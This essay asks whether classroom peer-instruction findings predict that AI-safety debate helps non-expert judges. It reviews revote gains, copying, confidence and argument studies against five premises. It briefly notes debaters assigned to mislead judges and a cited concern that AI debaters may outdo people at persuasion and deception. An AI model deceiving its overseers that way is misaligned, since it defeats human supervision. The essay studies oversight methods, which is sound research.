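# Does classroom peer instruction predict that debate helps non-expert judges?

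## The classroom revote, the judged debate and the inference between them

In peer instruction, students vote on a question, argue about it with their neighbors, and vote again. In AI safety research, debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Both methods are based on the assumption that an argument between parties who disagree helps someone pick the right answer.

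Teachers have used peer instruction since 1991, and students' second vote, taken after discussion, is usually more accurate than their first. *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?* (Tullis and Goldstone, 2020) lists benefits in subjects from physics and biology to entomology and philosophy, and cites a survey in which over a quarter of university physics professors said they used the method. Debate between AI systems has a much shorter record, so one might use the classroom results to predict how well it works. If students answer a question better after arguing about it, perhaps a non-expert will answer better after hearing two experts argue. Whether this inference is sound depends on what people do in the two settings.

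### The classroom procedure

Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, discovered peer instruction more or less by accident. According to Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques* (2012), he gave his students a test on the concept of force, written in everyday language, and found that two-thirds of them still thought about force much as Aristotle had, although they solved textbook problems well. When he went over the test, he explained one question twice and the class stayed confused, so he told the 150 students to discuss it with each other. Within three minutes they had worked it out.

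In the resulting routine, a class is a series of short presentations, each on one central point. After each one, the teacher puts up a ConcepTest, a conceptual question (usually multiple-choice) on the idea just presented. Students get one or two minutes to choose an answer alone and report it by clicker, flashcard or show of hands. Then they discuss their answers with the people around them for two to four minutes while the teacher walks around and listens. The teacher takes a second vote, explains the answer and moves on to the next topic. These timings come from *Peer Instruction* (Crouch and Mazur, 2001).

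In *Peer Instruction*, a set of slides for a teachers' workshop, Mazur (2023) uses a ConcepTest on whether the diameter of a circular hole in a rectangular metal plate increases, stays the same or decreases when the plate heats up evenly. The hole grows, though it is easy to think it shrinks if you picture the metal expanding into it. The University of Maryland's notes on a lecture demonstration of the effect explain that a circle drawn on a plate with no hole would grow with the rest of the plate, and that cutting out the disc inside the circle would not change this. A student who understands this can explain it in half a minute, and the neighbour can check the reasoning without having to trust anyone.

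To produce useful discussion, Crouch and Mazur advise teachers to base the wrong options on mistakes that students really make, and to aim for questions that 35% to 70% of the class answers correctly on the first vote. Above that range there is little left to gain, and below it the question may be ambiguous or too few students may understand the idea for discussion to help. The students have also done the reading before class. So the typical voter in peer instruction partly understands the material, and a good share of their classmates already have the right answer.

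The teacher urges students to convince each other by explaining the reasoning behind their answers, and Mazur has them look for a neighbour who disagrees. The classroom is adversarial to that extent, but students aren't rewarded for beating each other. They earn a small amount of credit for taking part consistently over the semester and none for being right. The exams contain similar questions, so a student who comes away with the wrong idea does worse later, and nobody gains from a neighbour's mistake. Some teachers do grade the answers, as Tullis and Goldstone point out, but even then students are rewarded only for their own correct answers. Other teachers show the results of the first vote before the discussion, so students know which answer is popular before they hear any reasons for it.

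### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. A person can teach a machine some tasks by demonstrating them. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can tell whether it did one. With still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws that the person would never notice. A second system could point these out, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so that criticism would need checking too. In a debate, two systems keep criticising each other until the dispute reaches a point that the person can settle. The researchers compare this to Go, where a novice cannot say whether a master's move is good but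 can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

In a judged debate, two speakers see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model and argues for neither side, decides which speaker won. One suggested instruction is to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so one speaker's gain is the other's loss, and it depends on the judge's decision even when the judge is wrong.

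Their running example is a choice of holiday. One speaker proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first speaker has no answer, Bali wins. The judge can decide without hearing about beaches or other destinations such as Hawaii, provided that both speakers are strong. A strong speaker picks the objection most likely to succeed, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed as well. With weak speakers, Bali may win only because one of them missed a better argument.

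Debate is mainly a training method. Once a system has learned to debate, users can take its opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. Proponents hope that a system trained against an equally able opponent will learn to open with the truth, because it is harder to sustain a lie than to expose one.

In the original proposal, the speakers choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experiments often assign each speaker a side instead, an answer to defend whether or not the speaker believes it. Irving and colleagues did this in their first test, which used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. Given six random pixels, the judge named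 the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time, even though the scoring counted a loss if any of the nine possible false digits could beat it. The improvement is large, but the programs could only select pixels, not misreport them, so the test leaves out much of what makes a verbal argument hard to judge.

Later experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues to the judge unopposed. The experimenter may assign this consultant the wrong answer, so the judge cannot safely defer. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opposition has helped them beyond what any one well-informed speaker would. Peer instruction has no such comparison. Its standard measure is the revote gain, the share of correct answers after discussion minus the share before it, on the same question. The gains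 reported in classroom studies and debate experiments can therefore be measures of rather different things.

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure without a judge. In "multi-agent debate", several copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and settle on a joint answer, often by a vote. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mentions a 2023 study in which models that argued and converged in this way became more accurate. This procedure is much closer to peer instruction than judged debate is, because the parties who argue also answer the question, and no copy wins anything by misleading another. The classroom comparison may therefore hold for multi-agent debate, but that wouldn't show whether debate helps judges.

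### The inference in five premises

Nobody seems to have published the whole inference from classroom peer instruction to judged debate. The closest is a remark in Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which likens debate to an experiment on paid online workers. In that experiment, reported in *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), workers answered a question alone, discussed it by text chat with someone who disagreed, and could then change their answers. Individual workers' accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points on a task about whether a sentence supports a given claim, such as that a person lived in a certain place, and from 66.7% to 98.8% on a word-association game. The workers had first passed a training course. In pilots with little training, many discussions were unproductive because one or both workers did not understand the rules.

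This is very nearly peer instruction without the teacher. Irving and Askell note that it differs from debate because the people who argue in the chat are also the judges. They see the two as similar in aiming to get better answers out of humans, but they do not argue that success in one setting predicts success in the other.

The five premises below are therefore a reconstruction of what someone must accept to expect debate to help non-expert judges because discussion helps students. Rejecting one of them would show only that the classroom results are poor evidence for debate. It would not show that debate fails, since debate has a separate rationale based on the contest between two equally able opponents.

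1. The revote gain is a real improvement, and discussion causes it. Students who discuss a question also get a few more minutes to think and a second attempt, and some of them may copy a neighbour who tends to be right. If that accounts for the better second vote, argument has produced no benefit that could carry over to anything.

2. Correct answers win through their reasons. Tullis and Goldstone set out two explanations for the better second vote. Talking a question through may make the correct answer look more coherent than its rivals. Or students may simply go over to whichever neighbour is more confident, which helps because confident students are more often right. Either process would raise the score in a classroom. In a debate there is one speaker on each side and both can sound equally sure, so confidence and numbers give the judge little to go on. The inference needs a truth advantage,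 a tendency of correct answers to win because of the reasons for them, over and above the confidence or number of their supporters.

3. The benefit reaches someone who only listens. In peer instruction the voter is also a speaker. Mazur's slides list what students have done by the end of the discussion: they have committed themselves to an answer, put it into words for somebody else, moved from the answer to the reasoning, and become emotionally invested. The judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reads a transcript. Perhaps reading is enough, but the revote gain comes from people who did more than that.

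4. The benefit survives when a speaker is rewarded for misleading. A student who says that the hole in the plate shrinks believes it, and is free to give up the idea on hearing about the circle. A debater with the wrong assigned side is not, because under the rules of Irving and colleagues a speaker who switches answers partway through loses. Mazur told Harvard Magazine that it is hard to talk people out of a right answer once they have it, which sounds a lot like the hope behind debate. But he was describing students whose neighbours meant what they said.

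5. The benefit survives a large knowledge gap, the amount by which the speakers exceed the listener in information or skill. Here Mazur's own account of why his method works is awkward for the inference. He thinks students explain things well to each other because they have only just learned them and still remember where they got stuck, whereas a professor who got past the difficulty at seventeen has forgotten what it was. The speakers in a debate are in the professor's position, or further off still. Nor can the designers of a debate close the gap, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes it a condition of any informative experiment: if the debaters know no more than the judge, one might as well ask the judge directly. A research agenda from the same period, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), raises a worse case, in which the debaters are also better than people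 at persuasion and deception. It lists as an open question whether humans could still judge accurately.

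## What the rise in correct votes measures

Premise 1 is that students' second votes are really better and that discussion makes them so. In Mazur's course in the autumn semester of 1997, Crouch and Mazur tracked how students changed their answers on every ConcepTest they discussed. When 35% to 70% of the class was correct on the first vote, many more were correct after discussion, and the rise was largest when about half were correct at first. Nearly half of the correct second votes came from students whose first vote was wrong.

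Some students switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Crouch and Mazur write that this happened 6% of the time, whereas Tullis and Goldstone, citing the same paper, give 13%. These figures can both be true because the 6% is a share of all answers, while the 13% is a share of the answers that were right at first. Together they imply that about 46% of first votes were correct (0.06/0.13), a figure neither text states. Tullis and Goldstone also report that 59% of the answers that were wrong at first became right.

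### Switch rates and the break-even point

These numbers are enough to reconstruct the second vote. Let p be the share of students who begin correct, a the share of wrong answers that become right, and b the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term is the share of students who were right and stayed right, and the second is the share who changed from a wrong answer to the right one. For the Harvard course this gives 0.46 × 0.87 + 0.54 × 0.59, or 0.40 + 0.32, so correct votes rose from 46% to about 72%. The second term, 0.32, is 44% of 0.72, which fits the remark that nearly half of the correct answers came from students who had changed their minds.

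Subtracting p from the new accuracy gives the revote gain, a − p(a + b). The gain shrinks as p rises and reaches zero at p = a/(a + b), which for Harvard is 0.59/0.72, or about 0.82. If more than 82% of a class began correct and the switch rates stayed the same, discussion would lower the score. So few students would begin wrong that more would switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

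The formula also shows why comparing gains across studies is risky. With the Harvard switch rates, a class that began with 30% correct votes would gain 37 points and a class that began with 70% would gain 9, even though students in both classes would be equally good at persuading each other. Comparing a gain from a classroom with a gain from a debate experiment carries the same risk.

Switch rates are available for several other courses. Tullis and Goldstone quote them from Morgan and Wakefield (2012) and from a physiology course that Giuliodori, Lujan and DiCarlo studied in 2006, and add their own from six psychology and educational psychology classes, with 208 students and 86 questions. *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) covers a genetics course, and *Do Students Really Learn from Peer Discussion in Computing?*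 (Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues, 2011) repeats that study in two computing courses. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Study | Wrong to right (a) | Right to wrong (b) | Break-even a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouch and Mazur, physics | 59% | 13% | 82% |
| Giuliodori, Lujan and DiCarlo, physiology | 57% | 7% | 89% |
| Morgan and Wakefield | 41% | 18% | 69% |
| Tullis and Goldstone, psychology | 28% | 5% | 85% |
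| Smith and colleagues, genetics | 42% | 8% | 84% |
| Porter and colleagues, computer architecture | 59% | 14% | 81% |
| Porter and colleagues, theory of computation | 48% | 28% | 63% |

In every row a is larger than b, but both rates vary a good deal between rows, so none of the break-even points should be treated as a constant. The rates also change with p. If they were fixed, the gain would be largest on questions that nobody got right at first. Crouch and Mazur found it largest when p was near 50%, so a must fall when few students begin correct, presumably because fewer neighbours have anything useful to say.

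In the architecture course, both switch rates varied with question difficulty. On easy questions, where 75% of students began correct, 86% of the wrong answers became right and none of the right answers became wrong. On medium questions (55% correct at first) the rates were 60% and 10%, and on hard ones (24%) they were 40% and 30%. So discussion did no harm on the easy questions, where the course-wide rates would predict very little gain, but it led many students to give up a right answer on the hard ones. On the theory course's easy questions, 81% began correct, and the switch rates that Porter and colleagues report (55% and 21%) imply a second vote of about 74%, lower than the first. Yet they write that every category improved. The discrepancy may arise because they average the rates question by question, and such averages need not reproduce the overall vote.

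### Copying

If students simply copied the answer of whoever sat next to them, the share of correct votes would not rise. A student who began wrong would have a right neighbour with probability p, and a student who began right would have a wrong neighbour with probability 1 − p. The share of students moving from wrong to right would be (1 − p)p and the share moving from right to wrong would be p(1 − p), so the two would cancel. At Harvard, slightly more than half of the first answers were wrong, so blind copying would have made b a little larger than a. In fact, a was more than four times b.

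Copying can therefore explain the gain only if students copy selectively, from neighbours who seem to know the answer. A student who clicks B because a neighbour said it was right raises the class's score without learning any genetics. This possibility bothered Tin Tin Su, a researcher on the genetics study, who told Inside Higher Ed that the existing research was only half done without an answer to it.

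To find out how often this happened, Smith and colleagues added an isomorphic question, one that tests the same concept with a different story. Sixteen times in a semester at the University of Colorado, students answered a question alone, discussed it and voted again. They then answered the isomorphic question alone, before learning the answer to the first question or seeing how the class had voted. The researchers randomly chose which question of each pair came first, so that the second would not tend to be easier. A student who had only copied a neighbour's answer to the first question could not use it to answer the second.

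Of the 350 students, 52% were right on the first vote, 68% on the second and 73% on the new question. Among those who had gone from wrong to right during the discussion, 77% got the new question right, compared with 90% of those who had been right both times. Even among students who had been wrong both times, 44% got it right. The researchers speculate that these students had begun to make sense of the idea but could not apply it until they saw a fresh problem. Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al* mentions that there were four options, so guessing alone would have given about 25%.

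These figures allow a rough estimate of how much copying went on. The estimate assumes that some of the students who went from wrong to right had understood, and would do as well on the new question as those who were right all along (90%), while the rest had copied, and would do only as well as those who stayed wrong (44%). Since 77% of the whole group got the new question right, about 72% of them had understood. The same calculation gives 78% for architecture and 74% for theory of computation. Porter and colleagues prefer a simpler measure, 77 divided by 90, which gives 86% for genetics, and 89% and 85% for their own courses. That seems too generous, since it credits discussion with correct answers that a copier would have given anyway.

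Even the lower estimate assumes that, without discussion, students who switched to the right answer would have done no better on a new question than students who stayed wrong. That may be false. Students weren't assigned to change their minds, and those who did so within two minutes may already have been closer to understanding the answer. There was also no group that went without discussion, and Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73* points out that some of the improvement may come from meeting the concept twice. The design rules out plain copying as the main source of the gain, but it doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of practice.

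The replication by Porter and colleagues is also less reassuring than its summary suggests. They took similar precautions, tossing a coin to order the questions and enforcing silence during the individual votes. In the architecture course, with 51 students, the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 73%, then fell to 65% on the new question. In the theory course, with 45 students, it rose from 49% to 59%. They report that students did better on the new question than on the first vote in both courses, but the branches of their answer tree for theory add up to about 49% correct on the new question, the same as on the first vote. Much of the loss came from students who had been right on both votes, only 62% of whom were right on the new question. The two questions in a pair may not have been as similar as intended, and Porter and colleagues suspect that "the same concept" has a looser meaning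 in computing than in biology.

In one of their pairs, the two questions were very similar. The first asked how long a program would take on four processor cores if it takes 100 seconds on one and 90% of the work can be split between cores. The answer is 90/4 + 10, or 32.5 seconds. The new question asked about two cores. Before discussion, 71% of students answered the first question correctly. After discussion 93% did, and 93% also answered the new question correctly. A student who had learned from a neighbour where to put the number of cores in the formula could answer the new question correctly. That takes more than copying a letter but less than understanding why the formula holds. Success on an isomorphic question is stronger evidence of understanding when the question differs more from the original. At the end of the semester in their algebra-based course, Crouch and Mazur set conceptual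 problems that differed more, using a new physical context and asking students to explain their answers. About as many students succeeded as had voted correctly after discussion, and significantly more than had voted correctly before it, though by then they had also had a whole course of other teaching.

### Groups in which nobody began correct

Students can't copy a correct answer from their group if nobody in it has one. On the harder genetics questions, the share of correct votes rose markedly on both the second vote and the new question, even for groups in which no student was correct at first. Inside Higher Ed reports that most of the discussion groups would have had no initially correct member, which sounds like an inference from vote shares rather than a record of who sat with whom. The arithmetic is plausible for hard questions. Groups had about three members, so if a fifth of the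 class is right and groups form at random, about half the groups (0.8³) contain nobody who is right. For an average question in that course, which 52% of students answered correctly at first, it would be only about one group in nine.

Sayer, Marshman and Singh (2017), in *The impact of peer interaction on the responses to clicker questions*, studied actual groups, but only nine of them. They grouped the 20 students in their quantum mechanics course by whom each student usually talked to. Over 14 questions, the average score rose from 69% before discussion to 85% after. When every member of a group began wrong, all were right after discussion 31% of the time, and all were still wrong 61% of the time. When one member began right and another wrong, all ended up right in 77% of cases and all wrong in 19%.

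The 31% is suggestive, but Sayer and colleagues had students vote again on the same question, so elimination could explain some of the rise in correct votes. If two students hold different wrong answers to a four-option question and each finds the flaw in the other's, they have two options left and an even chance of guessing right together. Finding a flaw takes reasoning, but it is a smaller achievement than working out the answer. The genetics result is stronger evidence on this point because those students then had to answer a new question alone.

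These groups are the best evidence that discussion does more than spread answers that somebody already had, but they are an imperfect match for debate. The students in them worked the answer out together, with nobody defending it from the start. The hope for debate is that a speaker who already knows the answer can get it across to a judge.

### More time to think

Lasry, Charles and Whittaker separated the effect of discussion from that of the extra thinking time in *Effective variations of peer instruction* (2016). They polled three groups, 86 students in all, twice on the same nine conceptual questions. Between the polls, one group discussed the questions, another reflected in silence, and the third did a distracting task that prevented them from doing either. Scores rose by 3% in the distracted group, 10% in the silent group and 21% in the discussion group.

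If the groups were otherwise comparable, nearly half of the apparent effect of discussion occurs when students just think silently, and the rest requires conversation. The small rise in the distracted group indicates how much correct votes increase when students merely answer again. The experiment cannot rule out copying, because the second poll repeated the questions of the first. The genetics study addresses copying but leaves open how much of the gain comes from silent reflection. To resolve both doubts at once, an experiment would need to ask an isomorphic question after silent reflection as well as after discussion.

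Until someone runs that experiment, a fair reading is that premise 1 holds for part of the revote gain. The raw difference between the two votes overstates how much argument contributes, perhaps by a factor of two. A debate experiment that compares a judge's answers before and after the debate has the same weakness, unless it includes a control group of judges who get equal time with the question but no debate.

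### Discussion against a teacher's explanation

Whole-course results don't help much in judging what discussion adds to ordinary teaching. Physicists often report these results as a normalised gain, the rise in the average score divided by the largest possible rise. On a standard test of the concept of force, the normalised gain in Mazur's course went from 0.25 under traditional lecturing in 1990 to 0.49 with peer instruction in 1991, and reached 0.74 by 1997. But discussion was only one part of the new method, and by 1997 the course also had different reading assignments, a different mechanics text and cooperative work in its discussion sections.

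The Colorado group made a closer comparison in *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011). They used 32 question pairs in two genetics courses, one for 150 biology majors and another for 62 non-majors. Between the two questions in each pair, students discussed the first question, listened to the teacher explain it, or did both in that order. The researchers chose the activity for each pair at random. When students only discussed the question, the teacher then announced the right answer without giving reasons.

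In the majors' course, discussion alone produced gains similar to those from explanation alone. The non-majors did not try discussion alone. In both courses, combining the two was about twice as effective as explanation alone. The strongest students gained the least from explanation alone, possibly because they stopped paying attention. For the weakest non-majors, discussion before the explanation added very little.

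The combination also took longest, at nearly five minutes in the majors' course, compared with about three for discussion and two for explanation. The researchers doubt that time accounts for the difference. In their experience useful talk runs out after two or three minutes, and they cite an earlier physics experiment by Lasry and colleagues in which a minute of discussion beat a minute of silent reflection or of looking at a cartoon. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody in the study heard a five-minute explanation. The design does rule out the idea that discussion is just a slower way to deliver the teacher's explanation, because then adding discussion to that explanation should have helped students little. The result is mixed evidence for debate, because the best condition ended with a trusted expert explaining the answer, and a judge with access to such an expert would not need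 the debate.

*A modified peer instruction protocol* (Lan, Lim and Ho, 2022) found that students did better after teacher instruction than after peer discussion. They answered a three-part question on Lenz's law, which gives the direction of the current that a changing magnetic field induces in a loop of wire, and had to get all three parts right to earn the mark. Different students received different versions, with the current in a coil running clockwise or anticlockwise and growing or shrinking, so copying a neighbour's answer helped little. Students then either discussed the question for ten minutes or listened to the teacher restate the general rules for about five, and everyone answered again with the current changed.

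With discussion, correct answers rose from 50% to 59%, a normalised gain of 0.18 that was not statistically significant. With the teacher, they rose from 43% to 64%, a gain of 0.37. This design rules out copying more firmly than any other here, and the remaining discussion effect is small. But the study used only one pair of questions and ran the two methods in different semesters. Much of the teacher's lead also comes from a single semester with 26 students, whose score rose from 42% to 81%. In the teacher's other semester, with 95 students, the normalised gain was 0.28, compared with 0.24 in two of the three discussion semesters. Lan and colleagues tested whether each method's gain differed from zero, but not whether the two gains differed from each other. They call the study a pilot, and its results should be treated as preliminary.

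A larger comparison, from university mathematics, is hard to interpret. In *Active Learning at Scale*, Vozzo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied a first-year course of about 550 students in Adelaide. Each week the researchers randomly chose which questions students would discuss and which they would answer only once. In both cases, the lecturer then revealed the solution. When the class answered related questions a week later, accuracy had risen by 34 points for the discussed concepts and by 7 for the others.

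However, those gains started from very different scores. Students got 43% of the discussed questions right on the first attempt, against 67% of the control questions. A week later the scores were 77% and 74%. At the end of the semester they were 70% and 75%, although the discussed concepts had gained more (42 points against 20). Most of the apparent advantage of discussion therefore comes from the different starting scores. One possible reason for the difference is that nobody stopped students from talking during the control questions. If many of them did, their single vote was a vote after discussion, and it resembles the second vote on the discussed questions, which was 64%. With that second vote as the baseline, the discussed concepts gained 15 points and the controls 7. Vozzo and colleagues don't make strong causal claims, and they note that some students may have followed the class's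 votes on the screen without speaking to anybody. The study shows that improvement on discussed concepts lasts for weeks, which a copied answer would not. But it doesn't show how much of that improvement the lecturer's explanation would have produced without discussion.

### Which questions students discuss

All of these numbers come from selected questions. Guides for teachers recommend holding a discussion only when it is likely to help. *Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* advises moving on if everyone is right, addressing the misconception directly if everyone has made the same mistake, and starting a discussion if the answers are mixed. *Ten quick tips for teaching programming* calls a question ideal if 40% to 60% of students will get it right the first time. *Research-Based Implementation of Peer Instruction* (Vickrey et al., 2015) describes a version in which the teacher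 asks for discussion if most of the class has answered wrongly.

Selection of this kind can inflate the gain. If a teacher opens a discussion because the first vote was low by chance, the second will tend to be higher whatever the students say to each other. This matters little in a lecture of 150 people, where luck moves the vote by only about four points either way, but it would matter more in a class of 20. Researchers have also found gains outside the middle of the range. Tullis and Goldstone found improvement at every level of initial difficulty in their own classes, and they cite an introductory computing study in which the second vote was higher on 70 of 71 questions.

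More seriously, selection limits what the results apply to. A ConcepTest covers material the class has just studied, the teacher knows the answer, and the teacher has usually thrown out versions that merely confused people. Vozzo and colleagues cite a physics study of counterintuitive questions by Ospanbekov and colleagues (2024), in which so many students gave up right answers that overall accuracy fell.

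People who want to use debate have in mind hard questions that a judge would often get wrong alone, so the hard architecture questions are probably a better guide than the average ConcepTest. On those questions, the share of correct votes rose by 23 points, from 24% to 47%, but mainly because three-quarters of the class began with a wrong answer and could improve. A judge choosing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time by guessing. At the same switch rates, 40% from wrong to right and 30% from right to wrong, that judge's accuracy would rise by 5 points.

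## Whether correct reasons win, or confidence and numbers do

If most of a class starts with the right answer, students who defer to a more confident neighbour or join the majority will usually improve, whatever reasons they hear. Premise 2 requires more than this improvement. It requires a truth advantage, which a question has when the right side wins more of the disagreements than we would expect from its confidence and numbers.

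### Three ways to gain eight points

Suppose 300 students discuss a two-option question in 100 random groups of three. If 70% of the students start with the right answer, about 34 groups contain three students who are right, 44 contain two, 19 contain one and 3 contain none. If each group settles on one answer and unanimous groups keep theirs, only the 63 split groups can change the score.

If the larger side always wins, 44 of the 63 split groups end up right, and the class rises from 70% to 78%. Suppose instead that each group adopts the answer of its most confident member. If people tend to feel surer of the popular answer, that member might also be right in 44 groups, which again gives 78%. Or suppose that neither numbers nor confidence matter, and the right side persuades the others in 44 groups because its reasons are better. The class still reaches 78%. A teacher who sees only the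 two votes can't tell which of the three happened.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when only 30% of the students start with the right answer. The mix of groups is then reversed, with 19 groups containing two students who are right and 44 containing one.

| What decides a split group | Second vote if 70% begin right | Second vote if 30% begin right |
|---|---|---|
| The larger side | 78% | 22% |
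| The most confident member | 78% | 22% |
| The better reasons, in 44 groups of 63 | 78% | 47% |

So researchers can detect a truth advantage only if they recorded how confident people were or asked questions on which the most popular answer is wrong. A low first vote for the right answer isn't enough, because that answer can still be the most popular one. Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, give the answers of about 900 physics students to a standard test of the concept of force. On one question with five options, 44% chose the right answer, while the two most popular wrong answers drew 25% and 21%. Most students were wrong, but a class with these votes would have improved by adopting its most popular answer. The same could be true of the hard architecture questions, unless one wrong answer was more popular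 than the right one.

### Confidence in six psychology classes

Tullis and Goldstone taught the six classes themselves, at Indiana University and the University of Arizona, and collected 1,657 complete responses. Students voted on each question, discussed it with one neighbour and voted again, rating their confidence from 1 to 10 each time. One question asked which of four behaviours is a fixed action pattern and not a reflex (the answer is male bowerbirds building elaborate nests).

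Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. Students tended to be more confident when they were right, but when partners disagreed, the final answers matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. Always deferring to the more confident partner would have raised accuracy to 69%, three points below the actual result. That difference is small but statistically significant.

Tullis and Goldstone also modelled the odds that a student who disagreed with their partner would keep their answer (the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of giving it up). Each extra point of the student's own confidence multiplied the odds by 1.25, and each point less of the partner's confidence multiplied them by 1.19. With both partners' confidence held fixed, being correct multiplied the odds by 4.48 (95% confidence interval 2.92 to 6.89). If a student with a wrong answer had an even chance of keeping it, a student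 with the right answer would keep it about 82% of the time at the same levels of confidence. Being right had about the same effect as seven extra points of the student's own confidence on the ten-point scale.

This is the best classroom evidence for premise 2, but students often ended with a wrong answer even when one partner had started with the right one. If both partners had ended with the right answer whenever either started with it, accuracy would have been 80%, a gain of 15 percentage points, but discussion raised it by 7. Tullis and Goldstone point out that a student may choose the right answer without having a compelling justification for it. A student who guessed correctly, for example, has no argument to persuade a partner with.

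Partners who agreed at the start changed their answers less than 3% of the time. The rate must have been higher when the shared answer was wrong, since the study's other switch rates imply that roughly one in ten of those students ended up right. The rest account for about half of all the answers that were still wrong at the end. Neighbours also agreed more often than chance would predict, probably because students of similar understanding sit together. A debate with assigned sides avoids the problem of partners sharing a wrong answer, provided that one of the sides is the right answer, because somebody always has to argue for it.

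The model behind the 4.48 figure accounts for confidence but not for popularity, and with 65% of first votes correct, the right answer was usually the popular one too. The gains on the harder questions don't rule out an effect of popularity, because with four options the right answer may still have been the most popular on many of them. The study therefore doesn't separate being right from holding the answer that most of what students know happens to support.

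### Questions that mislead most people

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, argues that a person choosing between two answers draws a few clues from a stock shared by people with similar experience. The more consistently those clues favour one answer, the more confident the person feels. On this account, confidence reflects how many other people would choose the same answer, so it indicates the truth only where most people are right. Koriat (2012) found that always taking the more confident person's answer helps on questions that most people get right and hurts on questions that most people get wrong.

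That study combined the answers of people who never met. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, let people talk. In one of its two experiments, 40 pairs of students judged geographical statements true or false, first alone, then jointly, then alone again. Koriat included some statements that fool most people, such as that Lima is west of Miami. (It is east of it, but people tend to picture South America directly below North America.)

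On the statements that most students judged correctly, accuracy rose from 79% alone to 89% together, then fell to 83% when they answered alone again. On the misleading statements, it fell from 34% alone to 21% together, then rose to 26% when they answered alone again. Students still became more confident about the misleading statements after the discussion. Another 40 pairs, who judged which of two irregular lines was longer, showed the same pattern. Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions in either experiment.

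These results resemble the upper rows of the table above, but a pair has no majority to join, so the popular answer must have gained its advantage in some other way. Deference to the more confident partner explains part of it. Across both experiments, the more confident partner was right 84% of the time on the ordinary questions and 31% on the misleading ones. The joint answers were right more often than that on the ordinary questions (87.5%) and less often on the misleading ones, where pairs did about as badly as the worse partner alone. Koriat suggests that the arguments the partners exchanged also had an effect. If each partner contributes different clues from the same misleading set, together they will find even more support for the wrong answer.

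This weakens the conclusion one can draw from the psychology classes, because discussion can have an effect beyond that of confidence and still lead people away from the truth. It also shows how popular opinion might influence a debate with only two speakers. A single judge has no majority to follow (a panel might), but the judge brings clues to the debate, and the speaker whose answer fits them starts with an advantage.

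However, questions about lines and longitudes offer little to reason about. A student who knows that Lima is east of Miami can say so, and perhaps describe a map, but can't derive it from anything the other student already accepts. The correct answer is more likely to win on questions where such a derivation exists.

### Problems that one person can prove to another

In the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

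Only 10% to 20% of people usually solve the puzzle alone. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 70% to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups. If groups had followed their majority, they would have done worse than individuals. The benefit also doesn't seem to require a shared goal. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. However, they could see from their payoffs how they were doing, and a judge lacks that feedback.

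Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested more directly whether reasons were responsible for results like these. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes in either case. If she is married, the pair in question is Linda and Patrick, and if she isn't, it is Paul and Linda.

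Trouche and colleagues gave the problem to 215 people online and showed each one written argument against their answer. The arguments came from earlier participants and contained no signs of confidence. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those could then justify it. None of the 19 who had understood the problem gave up the right answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were at least as likely to switch as those who were less sure.

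The researchers also tested whether the argument for "yes" had persuaded people just because it was better written. They changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, which really was impossible to tell, so the same argument was now invalid. It persuaded only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly, which shows that readers were responding to the logic. In another check, five arguments picked at random from those participants had written persuaded between 33% and 63% of their readers.

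Trouche and colleagues also had Swiss university students discuss the problem in groups of three to five. Correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had understood the problem before the discussion, and all 11 reached the right answer. In five of them, one student convinced group members who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

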